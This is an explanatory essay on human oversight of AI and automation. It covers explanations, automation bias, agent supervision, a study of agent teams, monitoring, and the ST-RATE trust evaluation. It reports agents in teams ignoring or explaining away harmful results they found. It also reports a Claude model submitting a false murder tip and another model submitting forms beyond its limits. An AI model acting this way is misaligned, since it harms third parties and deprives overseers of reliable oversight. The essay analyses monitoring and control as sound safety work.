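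Even this small gain may be an overestimate, because studies at low risk of bias had an average effect of 0.05, compared with 0.28 for those at high risk. Haag also compared explanations that highlight influential inputs, give similar examples or describe what would have changed the answer, and found no significant difference between them.

Five unusual results accounted for much of the disagreement among studies that compared explained advice with advice alone, so particular explanations may help or harm more than the average one does. In some studies, the people given advice alone also saw a confidence score, which may have narrowed the gap between the two groups.

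Accuracy is also an incomplete measure for a supervisor, because people can accept more bad advice without accuracy falling. Haag's analysis does not cover how long people took or whether they would notice a rare failure after months of good results.

### When explanations backfire

People may treat an explanation as a reason to stop checking. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 experiments on automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's advice over one's own judgement even when better information is available.

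The bias can be severe among professionals. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists AI suggestions for reading mammograms. The least experienced read about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Accuracy among the most experienced fell from 82% to 46%.

Complex explanations can make matters worse by adding to the person's mental load, as Cecil and colleagues found in a study of personnel selection. But Jacobs and colleagues found that very simple explanations could also mislead psychiatrists choosing antidepressants when the AI's recommendation was wrong. In another experiment, heatmaps helped radiologists when the AI was right and encouraged over-diagnosis when it was wrong, although the overall differences between groups were not significant. The radiologists may have looked mainly at the highlighted areas.

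An explanation seems most useful when it makes the answer easier to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that such explanations could reduce over-reliance in a maze task. A busy operator can check "Smoke behind the left-hand gas bottle" at a glance, but a list of 40 weighted image features gives them nothing to look for.

Designers can also change when people see the advice. Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that made people think before relying on the AI, for example by deciding for themselves first. People followed wrong advice less often with these designs than with ordinary explanations, but they liked and trusted the designs less. A company that chose its display by user preference could easily pick one that leads people to follow more wrong advice.

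Kupfer and colleagues found that people choosing job candidates checked an AI's recommendations more thoroughly after learning that it could make mistakes. Stressing their responsibility had no significant effect. This was one experiment with 93 people, but it gives some reason to doubt that making an operator answerable will by itself make the operator more careful. (Romeo and Conti found some of their studies in reference lists and their own files, and they looked specifically for work on over-reliance, so the review can't show how common the problem is.)

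### Supervising an agent over many steps

An AI agent pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out its own steps, such as editing files, running programs or filling in web forms. Small error rates add up over a long job. If each of 100 steps has an independent 99% chance of being right, the whole job has only about a 37% chance of being error-free.

The supervisor rarely sees every step as it happens. A live display of them all might not help much anyway, since nuclear crews noticed fewer problems in the plant when they had a display of their agent's activity. Supervisors mostly depend on records and prompts. Dykstra distinguishes what logs, summaries and tests are evidence of, and the same can be done for approval prompts:

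| What the supervisor gets | What it shows | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Log | The recorded actions and their order | The reasons for them, and anything the system did not record |
| Summary | A short account of the job | Steps or doubts that the agent omitted or misdescribed |
| Test results | How the work behaves in the cases tested | Every other case |
| Approval prompt | An action the agent is about to take | The earlier steps that made it seem necessary |

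Suppose an agent repairs a security flaw in a program, writes tests for the repair and asks a reviewer to approve it. The summary is clear and all the tests pass, but if the agent misunderstood the flaw, its tests could share the misunderstanding. A test that someone else wrote before the repair would be better evidence because it wouldn't depend on the agent's understanding, just as a glass gauge is better than a second display of the tank's level sensor because it doesn't depend on the sensor.

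The reviewer also needs time. Like a remote operator with too many ships, a reviewer who gets more requests than one person can check has to leave some waiting or approve them unchecked. A reviewer with enough time still needs the authority to refuse a request, even when refusing would delay the whole project. The EU AI Act's duty to give overseers authority would meet only this last need.

Unless reviewers have evidence, time and authority, their approval mostly records that they pressed a button. Dykstra calls this an "accountability ritual". When a human colleague signs off on a change, others can question or discipline that person, but when an agent signs off, nobody is responsible unless the organisation has decided who is. Dykstra argues conceptually and does not measure how often approvals fail. Organisations could ask for approval only before actions that are hard to undo, and leave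 enough time to check those properly.

### When agents share the work

Adding more agents does not guarantee more checking. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine agents running on the same Anthropic model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

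No program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people. Even with no unnecessary treatment, the average cost would be

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost. In each team, a manager agent split the work into eight parts, one for each of eight coding agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. On a different task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap. A good result from a single agent, or from a team on one task, is therefore a poor guide to how a team will perform on another task.

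Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, and more likely to ignore the harmful results they did find, explain them away or treat them as another agent's job. They were partly following instructions, because each coding agent's task covered only its own part.

Group chats did not reliably close the gap, nor did mutual reviews or making every coding agent responsible for safety. The most reliable solution was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and to make one agent the safety lead, with permission to change any file. Naming a lead without the written requirements worked well with three of the five models.

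These results support assigning fault detection to a particular party and giving it the means to act on what it finds. However, they come from tasks with a built-in conflict, and another AI model classified the agents' behaviour from transcripts. The safer programs also cost more, so the teams made a different choice from the single agents and were not necessarily worse at programming. A software safety lead can look for faults but cannot be held accountable for missing them, so a person or company still must be.

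### A false tip that went unnoticed

In July 2026 Anthropic was running an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 made up and carried out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders. The model submitted a false tip, and it took more than two months for anyone to find out:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the tip |
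|---|---|---|
| 18 July | The model submitted the tip | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovered it | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic told the police | 81 |
| 9 October | Anthropic published a report | 83 |

*Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic contacted them. They found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them. The spam filter had prevented any harm to an investigation, but nobody had detected that an AI model was submitting false information. Anthropic's report also disclosed a separate case in which a model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them.

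The Hindustan Times article *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that the police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic told them it had ended the test and added a validation step for future ones. That step rightly makes Anthropic responsible for detecting faults, because Anthropic knew what its test was doing and the police had only an anonymous message.

Better logs alone would not have solved the problem. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and making purchases, but not submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. A monitor that looked only for breaches of those instructions might have missed the false tip.

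The number of logs is a further obstacle. Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, and the earliest incidents it found dated from April. The search covered 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. A person who read one transcript a minute, eight hours a day for 250 days a year, would need about 4,000 years to read them all.

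Software therefore has to do most of the searching, and because faults are rare, false alarms are again a problem. A monitor that wrongly flagged one transcript in 100,000 would raise about 4,800 false alarms in a search of that size. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This is much faster than reading transcripts months later, but it might not have caught the false tip, because using public websites was part of that test.

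### Judging the whole system with ST-RATE

A plant can estimate how well a system will do its job even if nobody can read the system's logic. *Socio‐Technical Risk‐Informed AI‐Driven Automation Trustworthiness Evaluation (ST‐RATE)* (Khalid, Bui and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for doing this in nuclear plants. It defines trustworthiness as the degree of confidence that a system will "function as expected across its conditions of use".

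Their example is an automated fire watch. Engineers, operators, managers and regulators agree on an acceptable limit, such as how often fires may be expected to damage the reactor core. Engineers then build a joint simulation of the people, the automation and the fire. They run it under many conditions, including rare ones that were not in the network's training data, and calculate

trustworthiness = P(risk stays within the acceptable limit)

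Suppose the risk stays within the limit in 9,200 of 10,000 simulated cases. The estimate is then 92%, with some uncertainty because the engineers don't know exactly how fast smoke spreads or how quickly people respond. If 92% is too low, they can improve the design, perhaps by adding a heat sensor, or collect more data to narrow the uncertainty. ST-RATE rates the system as fully trustworthy for that use if every result is within the limit, and as untrustworthy if every result is outside it.

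Many earlier methods instead score qualities such as reliability and explainability. Khalid and colleagues describe one that relied on expert judgement and rated a reactor control system 78% trustworthy during development. A regulator would struggle to say whether 78% was enough. ST-RATE's figure refers to a definite limit. It can also include human behaviour, so a detector should get a lower rating if it gives so many false alarms that crews respond slowly.

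The result is only as good as the simulation. If the engineers leave steam out of it, the system could be rated 100% trustworthy and still miss a fire hidden by steam. The evaluation also takes place before deployment, so someone else has to detect failures in service. The companion paper that applies the method to a fire watch was still under revision in October 2026, so ST-RATE is a promising proposal that has no published test yet.

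### What carries over from older automation

Independent evidence is at least as important for a learned system as for the tank. A person looking at the welding area can see a fire without understanding the network. A second network trained on the same pictures would be a poor substitute, because it might also miss fires behind steam.

Engineers can still list the ways the camera, its cable and the processor might break. For the neural network, they also have to list conditions, such as steam, glare and darkness, and test the detector in each. They will not think of every condition, so someone also has to record the fires the detector misses in service and find out what they had in common.

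Operators' experience carries over less well with machine learning. Rail signallers came to understand their route-setting system over years, but a supplier can replace a learned model overnight, and the new version may make fewer mistakes overall but make them in different places. Romeo and Conti cite research by Duan and colleagues in which people tended to transfer trust learned with one AI system to another. A plant should therefore tell its operators about each new version and repeat its tests, including those the old version passed.

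The older argument is weakest where it assumes that showing operators the machine's reasoning lets them understand it. Designers can still show things an operator can check, such as what an agent has changed, what it will do next and whether it is operating outside the conditions in which engineers tested it. A message that steam is blocking the camera would give the fire watch's operator a good reason to go and look, even without an explanation of the network.
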